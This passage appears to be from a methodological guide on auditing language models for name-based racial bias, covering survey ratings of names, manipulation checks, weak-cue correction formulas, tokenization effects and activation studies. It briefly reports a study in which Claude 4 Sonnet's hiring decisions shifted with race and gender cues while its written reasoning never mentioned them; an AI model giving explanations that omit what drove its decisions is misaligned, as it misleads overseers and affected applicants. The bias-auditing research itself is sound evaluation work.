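Even when everyone reads a name's race as intended, the name can also affect what they assume about social class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys with 11,530 US respondents. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education, lower income and a lower social class than people with White names, and they ranked Hispanic names lower still. They rated Asian names about the same as White names on income and slightly higher on education.

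Three of those surveys also supplied the ratings in the 600-name dataset, so neither publication independently confirms the other. The dataset contains more than 44,170 evaluations by 4,026 respondents, according to *Validated Names Selection*, a web tool for browsing it. Besides the differences in education and income, respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White.

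These three surveys asked about race first, which may have brought stereotypes to mind. Crabtree and colleagues address this with a fourth survey that asked only about social class and found a similar pattern. They are more cautious about applying the results to real decisions, because their respondents had to think about a named person's class, while a hiring manager may never do so.

Their fifth survey is relevant to the hiring prompt, which gives the applicant a college degree. They told 1,858 people that a named person had a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from either a state school or an Ivy League school. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class at every education level. The difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but remained statistically significant. Giving Emily and Lakisha the same degree therefore does not make people see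 them as equal in class.

Names can also suggest traits other than class and citizenship. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, along with perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. They repeated an earlier experiment by Christopher DeSante to show that such differences can matter. An evaluator can use these ratings to look for imbalances in traits that might affect a particular decision, but a short list of names will almost certainly be imbalanced on some of the 26.

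### Two pairs from a public dataset

Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people on Mechanical Turk about 228 first names. Respondents rated how likely it was that a person with each name was White or Black and had parents with a given level of education, from 1 for "extremely unlikely" to 5 for "extremely likely". They also guessed the person's age. The ratings in Johfre's supplement give these figures for two possible pairs of men's names:

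| Name | White | Black | Parents graduated from college | Parents did not finish high school | Perceived age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaQuan | 1.45 | 4.60 | 2.68 | 3.10 | 23.9 |
| Connor | 4.63 | 2.45 | 4.21 | 2.58 | 28.2 |
| DeShawn | 2.05 | 4.24 | 3.35 | 3.11 | 29.6 |
| Cody | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 27.4 |

DaQuan and Connor give a very strong racial contrast, but they also differ by 1.53 points in ratings of whether the parents graduated from college. For DeShawn and Cody, that difference is only 0.02 points. The racial contrast can be measured by subtracting each name's Black rating from its White rating, then taking the difference between the two names. It is 5.33 points for DaQuan and Connor and 4.44 points, or 83 percent as large, for DeShawn and Cody.

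The gap between a model's responses to DaQuan and Connor estimates the effect of swapping those two names, which also differ greatly in perceived class. The gap between DeShawn and Cody is closer to the effect of perceived race with class held equal. Suppose a model favors Connor over DaQuan by 4 points. If it responded only to race, in proportion to these ratings, it would favor Cody over DeShawn by about 3.3 points. If it favored Cody by only 1 point, that would suggest that class, or something else that differs between the pairs, accounts for much of the 4-point gap.

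The evaluator can use birth records to build the claim statement's main comparison, in which each list of names matches its group's average background. In New York, 92 percent of children named DaQuan and 92 percent of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had at least some college education, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. By choosing among names like these, the evaluator can change a list's average class background without changing its racial makeup in the records, as long as people still recognize the names.

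DeShawn and Cody are also less closely matched than they appear. Respondents rated DeShawn's parents 0.61 points more likely than Cody's not to have finished high school, a slightly larger difference than the one between DaQuan and Connor. Each average is based on only 36 to 40 ratings, so the near-perfect match on college graduation is partly luck.

The 600-name dataset includes perceived income, which Johfre did not ask about, as well as education and citizenship. In the entries that Kim and Crabtree print, May Chen and Hong Le have similar average ratings for income (2.07 and 1.97 out of 3) and education (2.37 and 2.42 out of 4). Yet 78.9 percent of respondents thought May Chen was a US citizen, compared with 53.9 percent for Hong Le. An evaluator who checked only income and education would consider the two names interchangeable, but an employer worried about work permits might treat them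 very differently.

### Surnames, age and gender

An audit can use surnames to strengthen the racial signal. In Gaddis's survey, people read Black first names as Black 75.0 percent of the time when the names appeared alone, 82.5 percent with a Black surname and 66.5 percent with a White one. Surnames affected how people read White first names even more, and with a Hispanic surname people read them as White only 17.8 percent of the time. But only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames in the 2000 census belonged mostly to Black people. Several of those are also the names of presidents, which gives a language model many other associations with them. It's safer to spread the profiles over several surnames and to reuse the same ones when comparing two lists of first names.

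Names also suggest when a person was born. Johfre found that people perceived Bertrand and Mullainathan's Black names as significantly younger than their White names. For the women's names, Johfre's figures average about 38 years for the nine White names and 30 for the nine Black names. Anne had a perceived age of 51 and Aisha 27. Five years of office experience may look short for Anne and good for Aisha, so an evaluator could mistake a model's response to age for a response to race.

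Birth records are a poor guide to how old a name sounds. The average birth year of American babies named Anna since 1880 is 1948, but Johfre's respondents imagined a 34-year-old. It is also difficult to match Black and White names that sound older, because distinctively Black names tend to sound young. Leroy was the only one of the 228 names that people saw as both clearly more likely Black than White and over 40. For older applicants, the evaluator will probably have to state an age or graduation year in both profiles, then check that the names still signal race when that information is included.

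An audit of race should hold perceived gender constant, but many names don't clearly indicate gender. DataHub's *Unisex Names* lists more than 900 names for which at least a third of the Americans who have the name are male and at least a third are female. In Johfre's survey, people rated six names, including Jalen, as about equally likely to belong to a man or a woman. A list that uses Jalen to represent better educated Black families may therefore add uncertainty about gender.

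The problem is greater for some groups than for others. In *Are Brenda, Juanita, and Latoya More Feminine Than Jia and Neha?*, Goh studied names from five racial groups with 1,100 US participants. Participants rated Chinese and Indian men's names as more feminine and less masculine than other men's names. They were also less certain about the gender of Chinese and Indian names overall. If an audit compares Chinese men with White men using names alone, part of the difference may come from perceived gender.

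### Names outside the United States

American ratings describe what names suggest to Americans, and the relevant groups differ elsewhere. South Indian names, for instance, often indicate caste, which none of the American surveys measured. For Europe, *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin* provides 82,400 evaluations of 1,078 names by 8,240 respondents in nine countries. The researchers studied sub-Saharan African, Muslim and Roma names, and asked about religiosity, language proficiency and skin color as well as gender and socioeconomic status.

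An evaluator testing a hiring model for Germany should use name ratings from Germans, even when the prompt is in English, because categories and associations from another country may not hold there. If the product will screen applicants in several countries, each country needs its own list of names and its own comparison.

### Why human ratings do not show how a model reads a name

Without human ratings, an evaluator would have little reason to call a difference between two lists of names a response to race. But when the test subject is a model, the formula for a weak cue applies to the model's own association between the name and race, which no survey has measured.

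Human recognition rates don't measure how a model interprets a name. Although 89.1 percent of people identified Lakisha Jackson as Black, a model won't necessarily assign that probability to her being Black. One model may make the association almost every time, while another may treat the name mainly as an unfamiliar string.

People learn about names from those they meet and the media they follow, while a model learns from a far larger body of text, which may include lists of names by race, news about famous people and the research on hiring discrimination itself. The model could associate Jalen with Black athletes more strongly than the average survey respondent does, or associate Lakisha with studies of discrimination as well as with race. A cutoff based on human ratings could therefore remove names that work well for the model and keep some that don't.

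A name may also suggest a different class, age or citizenship to a model than it does to people. For example, people are about equally likely to think that DeShawn's and Cody's parents graduated from college, but a model may still infer different backgrounds from the two names. Even if a model gives the expected answers when asked about a name directly, it may not use those inferences when it judges an application.

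## Checking what the model infers from the name

A *manipulation check* is a separate test of whether a cue signals the intended attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey in Chicago tested this with human readers. For a language model, the evaluator asks the model what it infers from the audit's own prompts.

### Running the check

The inference question goes in a separate session from the hiring question. In a shared session, asking about race first could influence the hiring decision, and asking about it afterward could lead the model to name a race that fits a rejection it had just given.

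The evaluator includes the whole audit prompt, leaving out only its instruction to answer yes or no, because the rest of the profile may affect what the name suggests. For the administrative post, the question could be:

> The text below describes a fictional job applicant. [Hiring prompt] What is the applicant's most likely race or ethnicity? Choose one: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, another group, unknown. Choose "unknown" if you cannot tell or if several groups are equally likely.

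*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), a study of implicit bias in models' decisions, defines "unknown" in much the same way. The evaluator then repeats the question without that option. Suppose a model gives these (invented) results:

| Share of prompts answered "Black" | "Unknown" allowed | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with Black names | 20% | 85% |
| Prompts with White names | 0% | 4% |

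When "unknown" is an option, the answers show how often the model states a race based on the name alone. The forced choice shows which race it picks when it must name one. This model clearly associates the names with race but usually answers "unknown" when it can. If the forced choice had produced "Black" for 30 percent of both lists, the model's choices would not have depended on which list a name came from.

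It also helps to ask about the prompt with no name in it, because many models have a default answer. A model that answers "White" for everyone will label every White name correctly without inferring anything from the names. The difference in answers between the two lists of names is therefore more informative than the percentage of correct answers.

Refusals need to be recorded separately from "unknown" answers. "Unknown" means the name doesn't give the model enough evidence to choose a category, but a model may refuse even when it clearly associates the name with one. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how models represent race, labels every output without a valid category "Unknown". In a manipulation check, that rule would count invalid output as a real "unknown" answer about the name.

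Refusals may also be concentrated in certain prompts. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to guess users' characteristics from 8,011 conversations. The model refused 530 times, generally when the conversation was about a controversial topic. Dropping those cases would leave an unrepresentative sample. The evaluator can report a range instead. If a model answers "Black" for 60 of 100 prompts with Black names and refuses 10, its recognition rate is between 60 and 70 percent.

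The same procedure works for class, age and citizenship, on which models can disagree with people and with each other. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed 30 full names to four models and ten volunteers. The volunteers read Black names as lower in socioeconomic status in 56 percent of their ratings, while the models' rates ranged from zero to 93 percent. Names matched on class for one model may therefore signal different classes to another.

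### How often models recognize the cue

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest of these checks as part of their comparison of demographic cues. They started with 501 questions from an existing collection. In each one, a user asks for advice about healthcare, a salary or the law, and the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They varied the questions and added four types of cue, which produced 14.8 million prompts:

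- a note telling the model the user's first name
- a note stating the user's race, gender or both
- a translation of the question into African American English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real user from the relevant group

They gave the prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2, then separately asked each model to infer the user's race. For GPT-5.2, they used a sample of the prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black":

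| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names from Southern voter files | 11.2 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Names from mortgage applications | 4.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Names from Elder and Hayes's ratings | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Conversations, PRISM dataset | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.23 |
| Conversations, Community Alignment dataset | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

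Even GPT-5.2 missed the intended race in almost two thirds of the prompts with the most recognizable names. The choice of name list also made a large difference. The Black names from the voter files include Tyquan and Quanisha. Those from Elder and Hayes's ratings include Jackson, Naomi and Wanda, which many White Americans also have, so "White" may be a reasonable guess for names like these.

The wording probably lowered the rates too. Tonneau and colleagues called the task a forced choice, but they offered "Unknown" for texts with no demographic signal. They told the models not to refuse, and to resolve any doubt by choosing whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the US population. Since most Americans are White, this instruction could lead a model to answer "White" unless the evidence was strong. The rates therefore don't correspond exactly to either version of the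 check described above.

Morla and colleagues, by contrast, found that all four of their models identified the intended race of all 30 names, as did the ten volunteers. But they showed each name alone and used full names such as Lakisha Washington, with many of the first names taken from the 2004 résumé experiment. Any of these differences could explain the higher rate, as could the choice of models. Morla and colleagues warn that a profile could change how a model interprets the name, so researchers still need to check the audit prompts even after a perfect score on isolated names.

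The very low rates for conversations fit what Neplenbroek and colleagues found. On ethnicity, Kimi K2.6 scored 68.4 out of 100, lower than the 73.2 it would have scored by always guessing the largest group.

### How weak recognition shrinks a gap

The earlier formula for a weak cue also applies to models. Suppose that a model's decisions depend on a name only through the race it perceives. Let $a$ be the rate of yes answers when the model does not perceive the applicant as Black, and $a - d$ the rate when it does, so that $d$ is the true effect of perceived race. The model perceives a Black applicant in a share $q_1$ of the prompts with Black names and a share $q_0$ of those with White names. The rates of yes answers for the two lists are then

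$$\text{White names: } (1 - q_0)\,a + q_0\,(a - d) = a - q_0 d$$

$$\text{Black names: } (1 - q_1)\,a + q_1\,(a - d) = a - q_1 d$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (q_1 - q_0) \times d$$

For GPT-5.2 and the voter-file names, $q_1$ is 0.356. The published figures don't include $q_0$ for this model, but 0.02 is a reasonable assumption, because Llama 3.1's error rates imply about 0.018. If the true effect is 5 percentage points, the expected gap is

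$$(0.356 - 0.02) \times 5 \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

With the names from Elder and Hayes's ratings, the same effect would produce a gap of only 0.3 points, and for Llama 3.1 the gap would be about 0.15 points. Under the hiring audit's claim statement, a gap of up to 1 point counts as equal treatment, so an evaluator would detect unequal treatment with one list and miss it with the other, even though the model's response to perceived race was the same. A 5-point effect produces a gap of more than 1 point only if $q_1 - q_0$ is above 0.20.

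### Whether only perceived race matters

The formula fails if a name affects decisions in some other way, for instance because it is rare. Tonneau and colleagues partly tested for this with regressions that compared versions of the same question. The regressions predicted each model's answers from the race it had inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal (the cued race) and the prompt's readability. If only perceived race mattered, and the check measured it perfectly, cued race would not improve the predictions once inferred race was included.

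The table shows how answers differed when the race was Black rather than White. The healthcare and legal figures are percentage-point differences in the rate of yes answers, and the salary figures are dollar differences in the recommended salary.

| Model | Task | Inferred race | Cued race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Healthcare | +5.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Legal | +4.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Salary | +$427 | +$164 |
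| OLMo-2 | Healthcare | −0.8 | +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 | Legal | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-2 | Salary | +$339 | +$150 |
| GPT-5.2 | Healthcare | 0.0 (not significant) | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Legal | −0.4 (not significant) | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Salary | +$1,239 | +$238 |

Inferred race had the larger coefficient in seven of the nine rows, which suggests that the check picks up something relevant to the answers. But cued race was a significant predictor in all nine, and for two of GPT-5.2's tasks it was the only significant one of the two. When the researchers added controls for length, vocabulary, syntax, sentiment and politeness, inferred race remained significant in only four rows, none of them for GPT-5.2.

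Inferred race was not randomly assigned, so the coefficients on it aren't necessarily causal effects. Prompts that state the user's race are also heavily overrepresented among those where a model inferred "Black". OLMo-2 inferred "Black" almost only from such prompts, so its coefficients mostly compare prompts that state a Black identity with all the others.

OLMo-2 is also the clearest counterexample to the formula. It almost never inferred "Black" from dialect, so the formula predicts no gap between African American and Standard American English, but its answers still shifted. Among the dialect prompts, its healthcare and legal answers varied with readability, so the model was responding at least partly to the form of the text. Neplenbroek and colleagues found something similar with conversations, where the topic predicted advice much better than the user's demographics did. For example,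 models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searches, which younger users had more often. This can create a gap between age groups without the model inferring anyone's age.

Weak recognition might even increase bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) studied prompts in which the words "black" and "white" could refer to race or color. A safety-trained model produced 74.4 percent fewer race-related readings of its own internal states than the version without that training, and its outputs were more biased. The proposed explanation is that a model is less likely to activate its safeguards against discrimination when it doesn't register race. The study used ambiguous words, so the same may not happen with names, but the result is a reason not to assume that a weak cue always shrinks the gap.

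### Why correcting for weak recognition can mislead

Dividing the observed gap by $q_1 - q_0$ gives the true effect only when the formula's assumption holds. In that case, an observed gap of 1.7 points and a difference in recognition of 0.336 give a true effect of about 5 points.

Suppose instead that a model does not respond to race but says yes 1 percentage point less often for the Black names because they are rare. Dividing by 0.336 turns this into an apparent race effect of about 3 points. With the less recognizable names from Elder and Hayes's ratings, the divisor is 0.066 and the apparent effect is about 15 points. The weaker the cue, the more the correction magnifies effects unrelated to race.

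The result also depends on the wording of the inference question. In the invented results above, the difference in recognition was 0.20 when "unknown" was allowed and 0.81 with a forced choice. Dividing an observed gap of 1 point by these differences gives 5.0 points and 1.2 points, and the data don't show which is right.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in experiments on people. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show that the usual correction by division works only if the treatment acts solely through what the check measures and the check's errors don't distort the difference between groups. They reanalyzed an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news. Only 66 percent of those who received the tips passed all three comprehension questions, but they estimated that a larger share had absorbed the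 tips. Their estimates of the tips' effect were smaller than those from the usual correction.

Nakamura and Imai estimate the true share by combining three checks, a method that assumes the checks make independent errors. Three rewordings of the race question would probably violate this assumption, because the training that makes a model reluctant to name a race would affect its answers to all three.

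Keeping only the prompts in which the model recognized the intended race can also widen a gap that race didn't cause. Suppose half of the Black names suggest poverty, and the model recognizes 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the others. Names that suggest poverty then make up 86 percent of the Black names that remain. If the model penalizes such names by 2 points and doesn't respond to race at all, filtering raises the gap from 1.0 to 1.7 points. An evaluator could easily mistake that increase for evidence of racial bias. This could well happen in practice, since people also recognize Black names best when less educated mothers chose them.

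It is safer to report the uncorrected gap as the main result, alongside $q_1$ and $q_0$ from both versions of the check. If recognition is low, the evaluator can look for names that the model recognizes better before running the audit, then match the new lists on class again. Corrected figures can still show how large an effect the audit might have missed, as long as the evaluator states the assumptions behind them.

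### Stated inferences and internal representations

A model's answer about race comes from a different prompt than its hiring decision, and the two may depend on different information. For example, a model trained to avoid guessing race might answer "unknown" while the name still affects its decisions. Tonneau and colleagues caution against treating the stated inferences as direct evidence of what a model represents internally.

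A model's explanation of its decision may omit what it inferred from the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring prompts that included details about a real company. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the demographic cue, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that finds such cases by searching for attributes that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning.

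If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gave its probes a "no information" category, similar to allowing "unknown" as an answer, so that they didn't have to assign every user to a group.

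A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes of a small Llama model's activations predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7 percent accuracy, yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs. Its responses did depend on whether the message used language more typical of women or of men, which probes detected with 98.8 percent accuracy.

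Changing the activations and observing how the decisions change gives stronger evidence. Karvonen and Marks computed the difference between a model's average activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and did the same for gender. While the model judged résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along those two directions. In the open models, gaps in interview rates of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 points, while overall acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 percent. The adjustment also reduced gaps when the only cue was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, so the models probably weren't reacting only to the spelling or rarity of names. They could still have been reacting to class, because the average difference between text about Black and White people may include class associations.

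Measuring a model's activations can also help to interpret a gap near zero. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Yet its activations differed systematically between the two groups of names, and the difference grew through most of its layers. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller average difference. The nearly equal approval rates are therefore unlikely to mean that the model failed to register the cue at all.

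The researchers then added the average difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. When they multiplied it by 40 and added it in the model's middle layers, almost all the approvals became denials. At its normal size, it had no measurable effect on approvals, so the experiment shows only that the difference can affect decisions when amplified. The name lists may also have differed in class and name frequency.

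## Separating the attribute from name frequency and tokenization

An evaluator can match two lists of names on perceived class, age and gender, and confirm that the model associates each list with the intended race. Even then, the names on one list may be rarer in the model's training text, and the tokenizer may split more of them into multiple tokens. Surveys of readers don't measure either difference.

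### How common names stay whole

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model. In *byte-pair encoding*, a widely used method, a program starts with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring units, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and merges the pair wherever it occurs in the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose, such as 32,000 units.

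Suppose the sample contains Emily 1,000 times and Lakisha 10 times. The last merge for Emily might join "Em" and "ily", a pair that occurs at least 1,000 times, while the last merge for Lakisha might join "Lak" and "isha", which occurs about 10 times. The program merges more frequent pairs first, so it will probably reach the size limit before it gets to Lakisha. The tokenizer then keeps Emily whole, as a *single-token name*, and breaks Lakisha into pieces, as a *split name*. Longer names need more merges, so they are also more likely to stay in pieces. Another common method, WordPiece, ranks pairs by their count divided by the product of their parts' counts. This favors pairs whose parts rarely occur separately, but common names still tend to end up whole.

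A list of Black names usually contains more rare names than a list of White names, and therefore more names that are split into several tokens. Race, frequency and token count then vary together, even though this procedure does not use race.

The effect of splitting is hard to measure separately from that of frequency, because words inside the vocabulary differ systematically from words outside it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by comparing units that just made it into the vocabulary before it reached its size limit with units that just missed it. These units are similar, so a jump in the model's predictions at the limit is probably an effect of inclusion. A string with its own token was up to 17 times as probable as it would have been in pieces in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable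 in models with 850 million. Today's leading models are far larger, and the experiment measured how readily a model produces a string, not how it judges a person with that name. Still, it is good evidence that splitting can affect a model's predictions independently of frequency.

### Findings from earlier models

The first studies of this problem used models that are now several generations old. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, showed that a model can associate a common first name with one famous person. They gave GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019, texts ending in "Donald" and recorded the probability that the next word was "Trump". That probability was 99.0 percent after an opening about a CNN report, and still 34.1 percent when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend. The model's continuations of "Donald is a" scored 0.546 for negative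 sentiment, compared with an average of 0.331 across names.

Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short question templates with slots for two people, swapped the names, and counted how often the model's answer changed. RoBERTa-large, trained on a standard question-answering dataset, changed its answer in 9.8 percent of swaps overall but 34.6 percent for the name Hillary. After training on a different dataset, it changed its answer in only 2.5 percent of swaps. The names were mostly common and White, so race explains little of these changes. Evaluators should drop names strongly tied to one famous person, because matching names on frequency won't remove those associations.

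Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied less common names. They labeled 3,757 first names by predominant race and gender, and counted them in copies or reconstructions of the text used to train four models. Some of the results were:

| Predominant group | Median count in Wikipedia | Single-token names, BERT | Single-token names, GPT-2 |
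|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% | 21.1% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% | 54.1% |

The last figure for GPT-2 looks like a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's statement that White men's names were kept whole most often in every model, and because Black women's names were rare in the reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. The general link between frequency and tokenization is well supported, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.84 across the four models.

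Wolfe and Caliskan's evidence that models are more biased against rare names is weaker. In BERT, rarer names from minority groups were closer to unpleasant words in a test with 25 words of each kind, where the correlation between name frequency and pleasantness was 0.492. In a version with eight words, the correlation was −0.021. Correlations in the other three models ranged from −0.139 to 0.229 across the two versions. For gender, the pattern in BERT was the opposite, with common women's names more strongly linked to family than to careers.

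They also inserted every name into the same 1,000 sentences and compared the models' internal representations of it. The representations of rare names varied less from sentence to sentence, which suggests that the models used context less when processing those names. A second result seemed to show that the models had overfitted rare names to the few contexts in which they had seen them, but Wolfe (2022) withdrew that result in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a bug in the code. The corrected analysis showed no significant correlation, which removes the main evidence for the "overfitting" in the paper's title.

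An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate race and gender from token count. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and generated millions of wrong answers containing different words. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the question named Nichelle, for instance, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". This gave each name a profile of 736 such rates.

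An and Rudinger then tested whether a simple rule could sort names into two groups by their profiles, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. The rule separated single-token names of Black women from single-token names of White women without error. It could also separate Black women's names by token count. An exception was single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which it could not separate. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

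This is good evidence that token count doesn't explain all of the difference between racial groups in these models, but it doesn't show which group fared worse or by how much. An and Rudinger also didn't hold frequency constant within their groups, so frequency could still explain part of either result.

### Which names current tokenizers keep whole

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter file, through 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Several of the 12 treat names identically, so there are eight different patterns. Of the names, 23,095 stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 stayed whole in all 12.

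The group comparison used a narrower list of 7,469 names. Each belonged to at least 100 people in the records, at least 70 percent of them from one racial group and at least 70 percent of one gender. Among the White names, 47.2 percent stayed whole in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, compared with 17.6 percent of the Black names. The gap was wider between White men's names, at 64.8 percent, and Black women's names, at 12.1 percent. The rates for any single model are lower, because a name counts here if any one of the tokenizers keeps it whole.

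Nayeem and Rafiei then used a regression to ask how much of this comes from frequency and length:

| Predictor | Odds ratio for being whole in at least one tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher (log scale) | 2.94 |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | 0.51 |
| Black rather than White | 0.42 |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.47 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than White | 1.55 |
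| Men's rather than women's | 3.36 |

The unadjusted rates of 17.6 and 47.2 percent correspond to odds of 0.21 and 0.89, an odds ratio of about 0.24. Adjusting for frequency, length and gender raises the ratio to 0.42, so these factors explain part of the racial difference, but a large part remains.

The program that builds the tokenizer's vocabulary only counts strings, so that remainder can't come from the tokenizer responding to race. It most likely comes from the frequency measure. Nayeem and Rafiei measured how common names are among Florida voters, while a tokenizer depends on how often a string occurs in text. If books and websites mention men more often than women with equally common names, men's names will be single tokens more often, even after the adjustment. The same could be true of White and Black names.

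Capitalization and spacing matter too. Llama 3.1's tokenizer kept 9,131 names whole in at least one of eight variants, but only 5,148 in the ordinary form, capitalized and after a space. Tokenizers also split the same name differently. Nancy is one token in BERT, but An and Rudinger found it split into "N" and "ancy" in GPT-2. An evaluator should therefore run the tested model's tokenizer on the finished prompt instead of relying on another study's list. This is possible for some closed models, since OpenAI publishes the tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

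### What splitting changes inside a model

Nayeem and Rafiei next tested whether models represent single-token and split names differently when the names are otherwise similar. They used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. Each of their 200 pairs joined a name that all three models keep whole with one that all three split into two or three pieces. Both names came from the same racial group and gender, with 25 pairs for each of eight combinations. They chose the pairs with the lowest values of

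$$D_1 + \frac{D_2 + f}{4} + \frac{3\,(D_3 + D_4)}{2}$$

where $D_1$ is the difference between the two names in the logarithm of their voter counts, $D_2$ the difference in their number of letters, and $D_3$ and $D_4$ the differences in the shares of voters who belong to the name's main racial group and gender. All four ignore the sign, and $f$ is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. Take two invented names with the same first letter, held by 200 and 150 voters. They have five and six letters, race shares of 0.90 and 0.84, and gender shares of 0.98 and 0.96. With natural logarithms, their score is 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.66.

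Each prompt described a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient or a loan applicant, and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". The researchers didn't wait for the model's answer. They took its activations at a middle layer and converted them into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. Each adjective had a weight for how strongly it expressed the relevant concept. For fellowships, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For patients, a high score meant greater concern, so "worried" counted as 4.06 and "healthy" as −2.88. The score, which they call *concept accessibility*, is

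$$S = \sum_a P(a) \times w_a$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of adjective $a$ and $w_a$ its weight. Shifting 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would raise a fellowship score by 0.016 × (5.00 + 3.13), or 0.13, which is about the average gap they found.

They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer per model, then measured the gap on the other half. Positive numbers mean a higher score for the single-token name:

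| Task | Average, middle layer | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average, final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 (not significant) |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | +0.081 |

All four average gaps at the middle layer are positive, but Qwen accounts for more than 90 percent of each, and the gaps in the other two models are tiny. At the final output, which determines the words the model produces, the fellowship gap is gone and the hiring and clinical gaps are reversed. A hiring audit of these models might therefore find that split names do slightly better or that there is no difference.

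The pattern at the middle layer was consistent across names. The average gap in the first half of the pairs predicted 73 to 97 percent of the gap in the second half, depending on the task, so a few odd names can't have produced the pattern. The average gap was positive in all eight combinations of race and gender, and largest for Black names on every task. If splitting has a larger effect on Black names than on White names, a single adjustment for token count will be wrong for both.

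Nayeem and Rafiei also changed the activations, using a separate set of 200 pairs. In each pair, the model had to choose between two people with identical evidence for a single place. They computed a direction in the activations running from unfavorable adjectives to favorable ones, such as from low to high competence. They shifted the single-token name toward the favorable end and the split name toward the unfavorable end, then did the reverse. The difference in choice probability between the two edits was 0.153 for Qwen, 0.155 for Llama and 0.094 for Ministral. The choice moved as expected in all 200 pairs for Qwen and Llama, and in 195 for Ministral. For Qwen and Llama, edits along unrelated or random directions had smaller effects. For Ministral, the intended direction clearly had a larger effect than these controls only at a slightly earlier layer.

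These edits show that the models use the direction when they choose. But the researchers set the size of the edits, so the results don't show whether splitting a name moves the activations far enough along that direction to change a decision. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization causes the gaps. They couldn't observe how often each name appeared in training, and two names with equal numbers of Florida voters may have appeared at very different rates.

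### Matching and stratifying the names

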